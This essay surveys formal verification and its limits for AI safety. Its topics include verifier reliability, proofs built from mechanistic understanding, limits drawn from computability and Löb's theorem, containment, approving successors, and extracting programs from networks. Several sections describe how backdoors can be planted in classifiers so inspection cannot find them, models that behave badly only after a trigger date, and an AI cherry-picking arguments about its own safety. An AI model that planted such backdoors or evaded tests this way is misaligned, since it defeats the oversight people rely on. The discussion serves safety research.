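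Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One set of image classifiers in the 2026 competition was trained this way. The standard-width network built for changes of up to 2/255 labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% of them as both correct and robust. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

### Trusting the verifier

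Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "property holds" is much harder to check, because the competition doesn't require verifiers to produce a proof that a separate checker can confirm. Relying on that verdict therefore means trusting the verifier, which is a large, heavily optimised program.

In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers and the winner gave one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That result is impressive, but a test record is little evidence of how a verifier would handle a network built to fool it. Ladner and colleagues list proofs for "property holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal. Such proofs would let people use an AI-written verifier without trusting it, just as they can use an AI-written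 proof.

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while networks run on hardware that rounds, so a theorem about the idealised network may not hold for the one that runs. In 2025 the scorers initially credited one tool with proving robustness on 190 of 200 image problems and another with finding counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. When the scorers allowed for a discrepancy of up to a millionth, they counted 19 of the 190 proofs as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues had found that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another.

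### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

Ordinary verifiers treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. If people understood how the network works, they might use a short argument instead of checking a huge number of cases. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. Each model had a single attention layer and no MLP. If a list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of lists to check by 64.

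The models give more attention to larger numbers, then output the number that receives the most attention. This simple mechanism suggests a shorter proof. If the largest number gets so much attention that the others can't outweigh it even in the worst case, the answer is right for every list, and the lists don't have to be checked one by one. One proof strategy looks at no more than three distinct numbers at a time, and there are only about 262,000 such triples.

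The team wrote 102 proof strategies and measured how much computation each took and how high an accuracy it could guarantee. Proofs that took less computation generally guaranteed lower accuracy. A proof that uses a description of the network's mechanism must assume the worst about whatever the description leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful description guaranteed higher accuracy.

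This makes a proof a demanding test of an explanation. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues used proofs this way in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, also from 2024. Their networks had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, and earlier researchers had published explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues could not prove any useful accuracy bound from those explanations alone. Using their own, fuller explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Other follow-up work extended the approach to the MLP layer of a small model that does modular addition.

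These are all toy models on tasks with an exact right answer, and Gross and colleagues identified an obstacle that gets worse as models grow. Removing the understood pattern from a model's weights leaves many small errors with no pattern that anyone can describe. Suppose there are 100 of them, each up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they will mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1 or less. A proof must hold even if they don't cancel, so it has to allow for a total of 1. Over many layers, this worst-case allowance soon exceeds the signal, and the guarantee becomes worthless.

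### Guarantees about how often a language model fails

It is easier to establish the weaker claim that the model breaks a rule no more than a certain fraction of the time when prompts come from a stated distribution. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes three systems that support such claims.

BEAVER calculates bounds on the chance that a model's reply will comply with a rule, without using random samples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can work out the exact probability of any beginning of a reply. BEAVER handles rules that, once broken, stay broken however the reply continues, such as "never print a customer's phone number". Suppose the program has found that finished, compliant replies account for 70% of the probability and beginnings that already break the rule account for 10%. The other 20% is unexplored, so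 the chance of a compliant reply must lie between 70% and 90%. Further exploration narrows the range. The calculation is certain, but the range may stay wide for long replies because their probability is spread over many possible texts.

C³LLM samples whole conversations and uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to turn a count of failures into a range for the true failure rate. If 1,000 randomly drawn conversations contain no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, since a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Lumos provides a language for precisely describing the distributions of prompts that statistical methods like this one sample from.

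Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in a billion ends in catastrophe, we would need to sample about three billion conversations without seeing a catastrophe. The choice of distribution is an even bigger problem. An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random, and a model that misbehaves only after a certain date could pass every test drawn from an earlier period. A bound for simulated conversations also doesn't carry over to real ones if the model can distinguish between them.

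Moon and Varshney rank these guarantees above a finite set of tests but below a universal guarantee, which covers every case. They argue that no method acting on the AI itself can give a universal guarantee. This fairly describes language models today, but it is too broad as a claim about neural networks, because the ACAS Xu proofs cover every input within their specified ranges.

### Heuristic arguments

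The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a way to estimate the probability of rare failures from a model's weights instead of waiting for them to appear in samples. The method uses heuristic arguments, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument is a reasoned estimate that, unlike a proof, may be wrong. It treats quantities as independent unless someone points out a connection between them.

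Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two internal signals are both high, and each is high on one input in 1,000. With no other information, a heuristic estimate of the catastrophe rate is the product of the two rates, or one in a million. If it then turns out that the same phrase raises both signals, the estimate rises, perhaps to as much as one in 1,000. Even before that discovery, a proof that used only the two separate rates could not establish an upper bound below one in 1,000.

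This would avoid the problem that makes compact proofs fail. The 100 small errors in the earlier example would be estimated to total about 0.1 instead of 1, unless someone had a reason to think they all add up in the same direction. ARC hopes such arguments could eventually cover models too large for any proof.

Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument doesn't protect against a dishonest author, because it can mislead by omission. An AI arguing for its own safety could include every connection that lowers the estimate and leave out the one that raises it. ARC's researchers know about this problem of cherry-picked arguments, and a good solution would make the approach much more attractive.

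Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a practical version of the task in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), where they tried to estimate the chance that small transformers produce outputs too rare to show up in an ordinary sample. One method fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated to the rare case. Another searched for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrected the estimate for having searched. Both did better than plain sampling, but the search did best. That is mildly discouraging for ARC's programme, because an estimate from the weights would be most valuable when a trigger is hard to find, and a search can miss such triggers.

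### Why nobody can yet state "never deceives"

All of these methods need an exact property to prove or estimate. The engineers who designed ACAS Xu could write down ranges for five measurements, but there is no agreed way to write "this model never deceives anyone" as a condition on text.

Defining *X* is already hard. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases the inputs a network will meet in use have no precise mathematical definition, even when they are images. Researchers usually settle for small regions around known examples. That makes some sense for photographs, since a slightly altered picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. But in text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning, and two requests for the same thing may have no words in common.

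The safeNLP benchmark shows how much a proved theorem can differ from the behaviour it was meant to guarantee. Part of the benchmark concerns chatbots that should admit to being machines when users ask. Its designers took questions such as "are you a robot?", generated rephrasings, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew a box around each group of rephrasings. The verifier's task was to prove that a small classifier would recognise every point in the box as the same kind of question. Across these problems and others based on medical queries, the two best tools in 2026 settled all 1,080, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662.

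Those 418 proofs are about a classifier with roughly 4,000 parameters that sorts incoming questions, and none of them shows that a chatbot answers honestly. A rephrasing that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and many points inside it don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the counterexamples may be harmless. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between the numbers a network handles and the things people care about.

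Defining *Y*, the set of honest replies, is harder still. The same reply, "the backup finished", may be honest one day and a lie the next, so a list of forbidden sentences can't define *Y*. Requiring replies to be true isn't enough either, because "I found no errors" is true of a model that never looked, yet would mislead almost anyone. A truth requirement would also rule out false sentences in short stories, which deceive nobody.

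Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed one formal definition of deception in 2023, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Roughly, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent does not itself believe. They state this exactly, using a causal model that specifies what each agent can observe, what it can do and what it wants. To apply the definition to a language model, someone would first have to specify which numbers inside the network count as a belief or an intention, and how a reply changes its reader's beliefs. People disagree about all of these.

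Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and non-deception from their proofs for this reason. They work instead with conditions on the actions an AI takes, such as sending data over a network.

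## What logic and computability theory rule out

No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether that program will ever break a rule about actions, even one as exact as "never delete a file". The proof takes only a few lines. This proof and related ones fall well short of showing that nobody can ever verify or contain an advanced AI, though some writers draw that conclusion from them.

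### Why no checker works for every program

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If someone had a halting checker, they could write a program that runs the checker on its own code. The program would then loop forever if the checker returned "stops" and stop if it returned "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

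Now suppose someone has a checker for file deletion. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. run *T* on *I* in a simulation that can't touch real files;
2. delete a file.

The new program deletes a file if and only if *T* stops on *I*. The deletion checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other forbidden act. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, and a checker can easily decide whether a program contains a delete command.

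Even a short, readable program can be hard to certify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden act if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10^18, so the program passes every practical test. A similar program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could have certified that one either until November 2026, when Alpöge released the proof of the hypothesis developed with Claude, which two independent proof checkers then accepted. The obstacle to certifying that program was a hard mathematical problem, not Rice's theorem.

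### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this argument to AI. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that decides whether program *R* will harm humans given the state of the world, *D*, as input. They define a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. Deciding whether HaltHarm is harmful would solve the halting problem, so the function can't exist.

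The argument extends from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program on any input and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans.

Their definition of containment is very demanding, because the strategy must allow everything harmless as well as block everything harmful. A sealed box that lets nothing out would prevent the harm but fail the definition. A containment layer could also let HaltHarm compute indefinitely and block the harmful operation when the program attempts it, without having to predict what the program will do. This works for acts that the layer can recognise, such as deleting a file. Nobody can write a recogniser for "harms humans", but that is a problem of specification, unrelated to the halting problem.

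Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected on other grounds in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. They add that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

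The point about particular programs seems right. The suggestion about subroutines is weaker, since many AI agents now routinely write and run code, and banning this would make them much less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that problems such as epidemics and climate change are too broad for the restricted programs that formal verification can handle. But a proof about the containment layer covers any program the AI runs, so the AI doesn't need to be restricted in this way.

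### What every rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run, using a rulebook of permitted programs. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- programs can carry out any computation, with no limit on time or memory;
- the rule depends only on what a program visibly does;
- every program in the rulebook has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a procedure can check in finite time.

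Under these assumptions, no rulebook for a "never do this" rule can list every safe program and exclude every unsafe one. A list of unsafe programs can be complete, because a certificate of violation only has to give the step at which the violation happens. Neither the list of safe programs nor the list of unsafe ones can be complete for the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, or for the rule that every request must eventually get an answer.

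If a rulebook is sound, meaning that it never permits an unsafe program, we can write a safe program that it omits. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the rulebook would permit an unsafe program, so none exists, and the program searches forever without doing harm. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's certificate checker. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

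A time limit makes the question decidable, since the gatekeeper can run a program for the whole period and see what happens. However, no checker that is always right can be much faster than this for every program, because a program could run the checker on its own code and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Limiting memory doesn't help much either, because a machine with only 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 possible states, and a checker that is always right could need roughly that many steps for some programs.

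Such cases are rare among randomly generated programs. Pérez-Acle ran a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6% of those that could be classified were unsafe. Watching for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. This is reassuring only about accidents, because a hostile AI could choose to write one of the rare programs.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let *x* be a record of one interaction, containing the AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system and any sufficiently large *n*, the system cannot prove that a particular *x* both complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*. If it could, a program could search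 through all proofs until it found such a proof, then print the *x* in it. That program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes about log *n* digits, so for large *n* the program would be shorter than *n* and *x* could not have complexity above *n*.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't depend on what the policy requires. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that no such system can prove that any string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. Hasan assumes that at least a fixed fraction of strings (at infinitely many lengths) comply with the policy, which guarantees that complex compliant interactions exist, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all of them. That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the policy says that a car must choose a speed below 50, and *x* includes an hour of noisy camera footage. *x* is then extremely complex, but the verifier only has to check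 that the chosen speed is below 50.

### The price of refusing whatever lacks a proof

None of these theorems rules out a gatekeeper that can refuse a program without showing that the program is unsafe. Such a gatekeeper admits only programs with a valid proof of safety, so it can err only by refusing safe ones. Tegmark and Omohundro's chips would work this way. Linux already does something similar with eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of the operating system. The eBPF verifier rejects any program it can't prove safe.

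The number of safe programs refused depends on how good the proofs are. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on every possible machine of a simple type with three to five states. The rule admits a machine only if the forbidden act appears nowhere in it. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful methods settled 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, with no mistakes.

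When a verifier refuses to approve a program because it can't prove that the program obeys a simple prohibition, the problem may be easy to fix. If the program never deletes files, adding a filter that blocks deletions doesn't change what it does, and the filtered version is easy to prove safe. A requirement that every request eventually get an answer has no equally easy fix. A time limit with a default reply would guarantee an answer, but it would also cut off slow computations that would have given correct answers.

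### Systems that change themselves

A safety certificate for a program may not apply after the program modifies itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) represents self-modification as a computable procedure that turns any program into its next version. It proves that, under three assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status. The next version's behaviour must depend only on what the current program computes. The procedure must make at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe, and so must its next version. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status when modified".

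The assumption about silent programs excludes simple prohibitions, because a program that does nothing never breaks one. This isn't a serious weakness, since the same argument gives a similar theorem for prohibitions. A bigger problem is the paper's conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. If each version of an AI can answer questions on one more topic than the last, but all versions act through the same containment layer, then a proof that the layer blocks deletions covers every version, even though the AI never stops changing.

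Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AIs leads to an endless regress, because anything able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that needs auditing. This may be true of a supervisor that has to work everything out alone, but it is false if the AI must supply a proof, because the 300-line checker for Metamath can check a proof however capable its author is.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automated gate that always reaches a decision can accept every update that improves a system and reject all others. If the old version fails at some task, a new version can run the gate on itself, then fail at the task if the gate accepts it and succeed if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. They also prove that a gate that makes random choices cannot achieve an error rate of at most one third. A gate that demands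 proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

Testing with a time limit makes a reliable gate possible, but the gate can only ensure improvement as measured by that test. Suppose a system can do ten tasks, all too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to pass and breaks another that is still slow. The gate approves every update because the score rises each time. After five updates, the score is 5, but the system can do only five of the original ten tasks. Moser and colleagues suggest occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

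Small error rates also add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines when a gate can accept infinitely many improvements while the chances of accepting a dangerous change add up to a finite total. A gate with a fixed error rate can't do this, because the total grows without limit as it checks more dangerous changes. If a gate has a one-in-a-million chance of accepting each dangerous change, independently of the others, then after a million such changes the chance that it has accepted at least one is about 63%. A gate that accepts only changes proven safe avoids this build-up, provided its trusted base is correct.

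### Why a system cannot vouch for itself

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

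In the simplest case of the proof, the system *A* is deterministic and always gives an answer. A program can be written to run *A* on the program's own code, loop forever if *A* answers that the program always stops, and otherwise stop at once. If *A* is accurate, it can't give that answer, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can conclude this from the argument, but *A* itself can't give that answer. The same holds for whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that *A* always finishes and enters no harmful state itself.

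The paper stresses that its result concerns the worst case, and a system that answers "don't know" about a contrived program could still be extremely capable. People have the same limitation. Suppose somebody asks Alice, "Will you answer no to this question?" Neither "yes" nor "no" would be true, so she stays silent, and a bystander can then correctly say that she didn't answer no.

A more important question is what would happen if *A* could rely on its own accuracy. It could then follow the same argument and announce that the program stops, and the program would loop forever. Martin Löb proved a general version of this limit in 1955. Let *S* be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if *S* proves "if *S* proves *p*, then *p* is true", then *S* proves *p*. The proof uses a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *S* proves *L*, then *p*":

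1. If *S* proves *L*, it can also confirm that it has done so. Combining this with what *L* states, it proves *p*.
2. *S* can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if *S* proves *L*, then *S* proves *p*".
3. By assumption, *S* proves "if *S* proves *p*, then *p*". Together with step 2, this gives "if *S* proves *L*, then *p*", which is *L*.
4. So *S* proves *L*, and by step 1 it proves *p*.

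Let *p* be "0 = 1". If *S* could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove its own reliability only for statements it can already prove. This is why the proofs about the checkers con-leche and con-ron have to assume that set theory is sound. People can still have good reasons to trust *S*, and a proof of its soundness within *S* would be weak evidence anyway, because an unsound system might produce one too.

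### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem matters when an AI has to approve its own replacement. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* explains that an AI that improves itself must reason reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent. It can't foresee each of their actions, so it needs a general argument.

Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved in the formal system *S* that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule. The AI can't conclude from this rule alone that whatever its successor does will be safe. It would also need to prove "if *S* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe", and by Löb's theorem it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. As Weaver notes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), it is odd that the machine can predict how each verification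 will turn out but still has to carry it out in full. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty, because Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for bounded proofs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

The successor could use a weaker proof system that *S* can prove sound, but then each generation would be weaker than the last. Another option is to add a stronger assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the principle "if provable, then true" in the proof assistant HOL4 by assuming the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists. The machine can then rely on its old proof system, but only by using a new assumption that it hasn't proved.

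A simpler solution is to let the AI approve any successor that it can prove will act only on valid proofs in *S*, without also proving that *S* is sound. Weaver says that changing the machine's criteria for acting would easily handle these paradoxes. With this solution, *S* belongs to the trusted base, and successors can't move to a better logic without outside approval, which is arguably an advantage for people who want to keep control of the checker. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* takes a related approach to self-modifying programs, requiring each modification to carry a proof so that people can prove properties of the whole system.

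An AI might also settle for high probability rather than proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. It also sketches conditions under which such agents would preserve their properties over time. ARC's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that heuristic estimators might be able to trust themselves too, though nobody yet knows how to build a satisfactory one.

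Haider draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, arguing from Löb's theorem that complete verification of a system's safety is impossible, so no containment can be foolproof. This confuses proving that a system is safe with proving that the proof system is sound. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the first kind of proof, and engineers can prove in the proof system *S* that a successor's containment layer blocks every deletion. They still have to trust *S*, as they did for every proof before the successor existed.

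### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Rice's theorem and its relatives apply to checkers that must handle every program. A result from cryptography is more worrying in practice, because it applies to standard ways of training a network and to an inspector with limited computing time. It concerns backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that change a network's output when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues showed how someone who trains a classifier could plant a backdoor that lets them change its answer to almost any input by altering the input slightly.

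One method of planting a backdoor in a neural network uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The network behaves normally unless the fine details of the input contain a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Someone who examined the network itself might still notice the part that checks signatures.

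Their other main method hides the backdoor even from someone with the complete network and its training data. It applies to certain networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm but hides a secret pattern in the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from random ones, so no efficient inspection can distinguish the network from one without a backdoor.

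This also limits proofs of robustness. A sound verifier can't certify a backdoored network as robust against the changes that trigger its backdoor. If a fast verifier could regularly certify honest networks of the same type, its verdicts would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Fast verifiers will therefore almost always fail to prove that networks of this type are robust, even when they are.

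The result doesn't show that every network could contain such a backdoor, or that ordinary training would produce one by accident. The version that survives full inspection depends on the attacker choosing the random numbers used in training. It would fail if the buyer supplied those numbers and could confirm that training had used them.

We can also sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for tasks where the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function *f*, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). To find *f*(*x*) when *x* may contain a trigger, we choose a random *r*, ask the model only for its answers to *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtract the second from the first. In clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around, each of these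 inputs taken alone is completely random, whatever *x* the attacker chose. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, this method gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time. Repeating it with new values of *r* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

Linear functions over ordinary numbers need more care, but the researchers have methods for those and some other functions. All of these methods require knowing something about the structure of the correct answers in advance, and nobody knows of a suitable structure for tasks such as writing software or giving medical advice.

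## Whether a capable AI could make itself inspectable

People can read only parts of a large network and prove very little about it, but a capable enough AI might translate what it knows into a form that people can check. Tegmark (2025) conjectured in *Provably Safe AI*, a short November talk, that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. Cats can't express any of their knowledge as a program, while people can write a modest fraction of theirs in Python. If the trend continues, a system close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing and exporting its own knowledge.

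Two species are too few to establish a trend, and cats also lack language, which may matter more here than intelligence in general. Among people, getting better at a skill doesn't reliably make it easier to write down. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that a child is seriously ill and still struggle to give a rule for recognising this.

Tegmark's plan follows the 2023 proposal. A powerful network learns something useful, an AI extracts that knowledge as a program with a proof, and people deploy only the program. In his example, if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him for the code and verify it instead of putting him on board to steer.

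Under this plan, the program doesn't have to match the network, because the program runs in the network's place and the proof is about the program.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro described two ways to do the extraction. The AI could export its own knowledge, but they feared that this might take human-level general intelligence, by which time it could be too late. Or a second AI with full access to the first one's parameters could do it, which they call "artificial neuroscience". The blog Bayesian Investor points out that both ways require training the network first, which means running it, unproven, on the hardware that is supposed to run only proven software. So the plan still needs a way to contain the network while it learns.

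The conjecture also needs a stricter definition of "export". Any network is already a program, made up of a few lines of arithmetic and a huge table of parameters, and printing that out wouldn't help anyone verify it. The exported program needs a structure simple enough for someone to prove useful properties of it.

### Turning small networks into Python

Tegmark's group tried the second kind of extraction, using a fixed procedure in place of an AI neuroscientist. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, worked with recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and keep a "hidden state", a few numbers that they update at each step. Their method, MIPS, works as follows:

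1. Train networks of many sizes on a task and look for the smallest one that makes no mistakes in testing.
2. Rewrite its parameters in a simpler form that leaves its behaviour unchanged, and round those that are almost whole numbers.
3. Work out which whole numbers or bits the hidden states stand for.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that give the right next state and output, and put them into a Python loop.

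For the third step, suppose the hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is 1.5*k* + 0.2, with *k* equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network apparently stores a whole number *k* in a scaled and shifted form.

In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The program it produced uses the method children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues then proved that this program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones far longer than any the network was given. They had to write the proof by hand in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification.

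MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS's 30 failures now matter more than the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. The team had kept only tasks that its networks learned perfectly, so in each failure MIPS could not extract what the network had learned. One of the failed tasks was keeping track of the largest number so far, which takes one line of Python. Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures to noise in the hidden states and to networks that compute with continuous quantities where MIPS expects whole numbers.

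In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) later extracted programs from transformers. Their method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks common to both, and also handled continuous quantities. But they used a transformer built for the purpose, which keeps each variable separate and settles into discrete choices during training. They cite superposition as the main obstacle to extracting programs from an ordinary transformer.

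In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied ordinary language models one attention head at a time. Attention heads are the units that determine which earlier words a model draws on. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of its attention patterns and asked for a Python function that predicts them from the text. The best programs overlapped with the real patterns by 69% on average in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion. Tegmark might find this somewhat encouraging, since the fit improved with size. However, the three models came from different developers, and the same outside model wrote all the programs, so the result doesn't show that networks get better at exporting their own knowledge.

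The programs also describe only which tokens a head attends to, not what information it moves or what the MLP layers do with that information. Replacing the best-matched quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16% in the best case. In two of the models, deleting the heads that were easiest to match did about as little damage to benchmark scores as replacing them with programs.

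### Language models that read other networks

In 2026 researchers became able to test the second AI in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme. A group at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read the raw parameters of small networks and write new networks without any training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days checking this (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They had Astra write a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. They then gave the network's parameters and the game's rules to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Neither was allowed to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and the work took about five minutes.

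That is a complete extraction of the kind Tegmark wants, but from an unusually easy network. Astra had designed a set of rules and translated them into parameters, only 815 of which were nonzero out of 20,486. Ordinary training makes nearly all of them nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could work out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. It did better at a cruder task. In all 10 runs, it picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger phrase or described the bad behaviour it caused.

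An AI's explanation of a network's weights can sound convincing and still be wrong. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the parameters of small image classifiers, with no tools. One of them sorted satellite photographs into types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude said it classified animal photographs and matched a famous public dataset. It labelled one output "frog", though the feature favouring that output responds most strongly to trees. Claude's arithmetic on individual layers was accurate, but it filled in the meaning from what such networks usually do. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, found the same habit when Claude was asked what language three small text models had learned. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, though only one of the three had learned English.

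Size is a further problem. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra without tools read networks of 353 parameters reliably but did worse at 3,457. Training a model specifically to read parameters helps. Ahmed reports that *Weight Oracles* (2026) reached up to 99% accuracy at simulating small transformers, with ordinary code doing part of the arithmetic. But simulating a network falls short of explaining it, and these transformers are far smaller than the language models people use.

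### Knowledge that has no short program

Better extraction can't find a short program where none exists, and nobody has a compact rule for recognising a handwritten 9. Goworek and colleagues used this problem to test the limits of Astra's ability, asking it to write a digit-reading network in one reply, with no images to learn from. Its networks averaged about 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average image of each digit and 97% for ordinary training. The conditions were harsh, and a model allowed to write and test code would surely do better. Even so, Astra has learned what a 9 looks like but could write only a rough version of that knowledge into a network.

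Plenty of office work is similar. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) lists spotting the important lines in a log, repairing malformed data files and ranking search results by what the user meant. Because rules work badly for these tasks, it turns a description of each one into a small neural component, which is the opposite of what Tegmark proposes.

Tegmark gave a partial answer in an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*. He predicted that the vast majority of a large language model's parameters would turn out to store facts, which could be moved into a database, leaving a much smaller set of algorithms to prove things about. This would make a model far easier to inspect. But while a proof can show that a program never recommends more than the maximum dose listed for a drug, it can't show that the listed dose is right. It also isn't obvious that a doctor's judgement can be divided into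 facts and algorithms.

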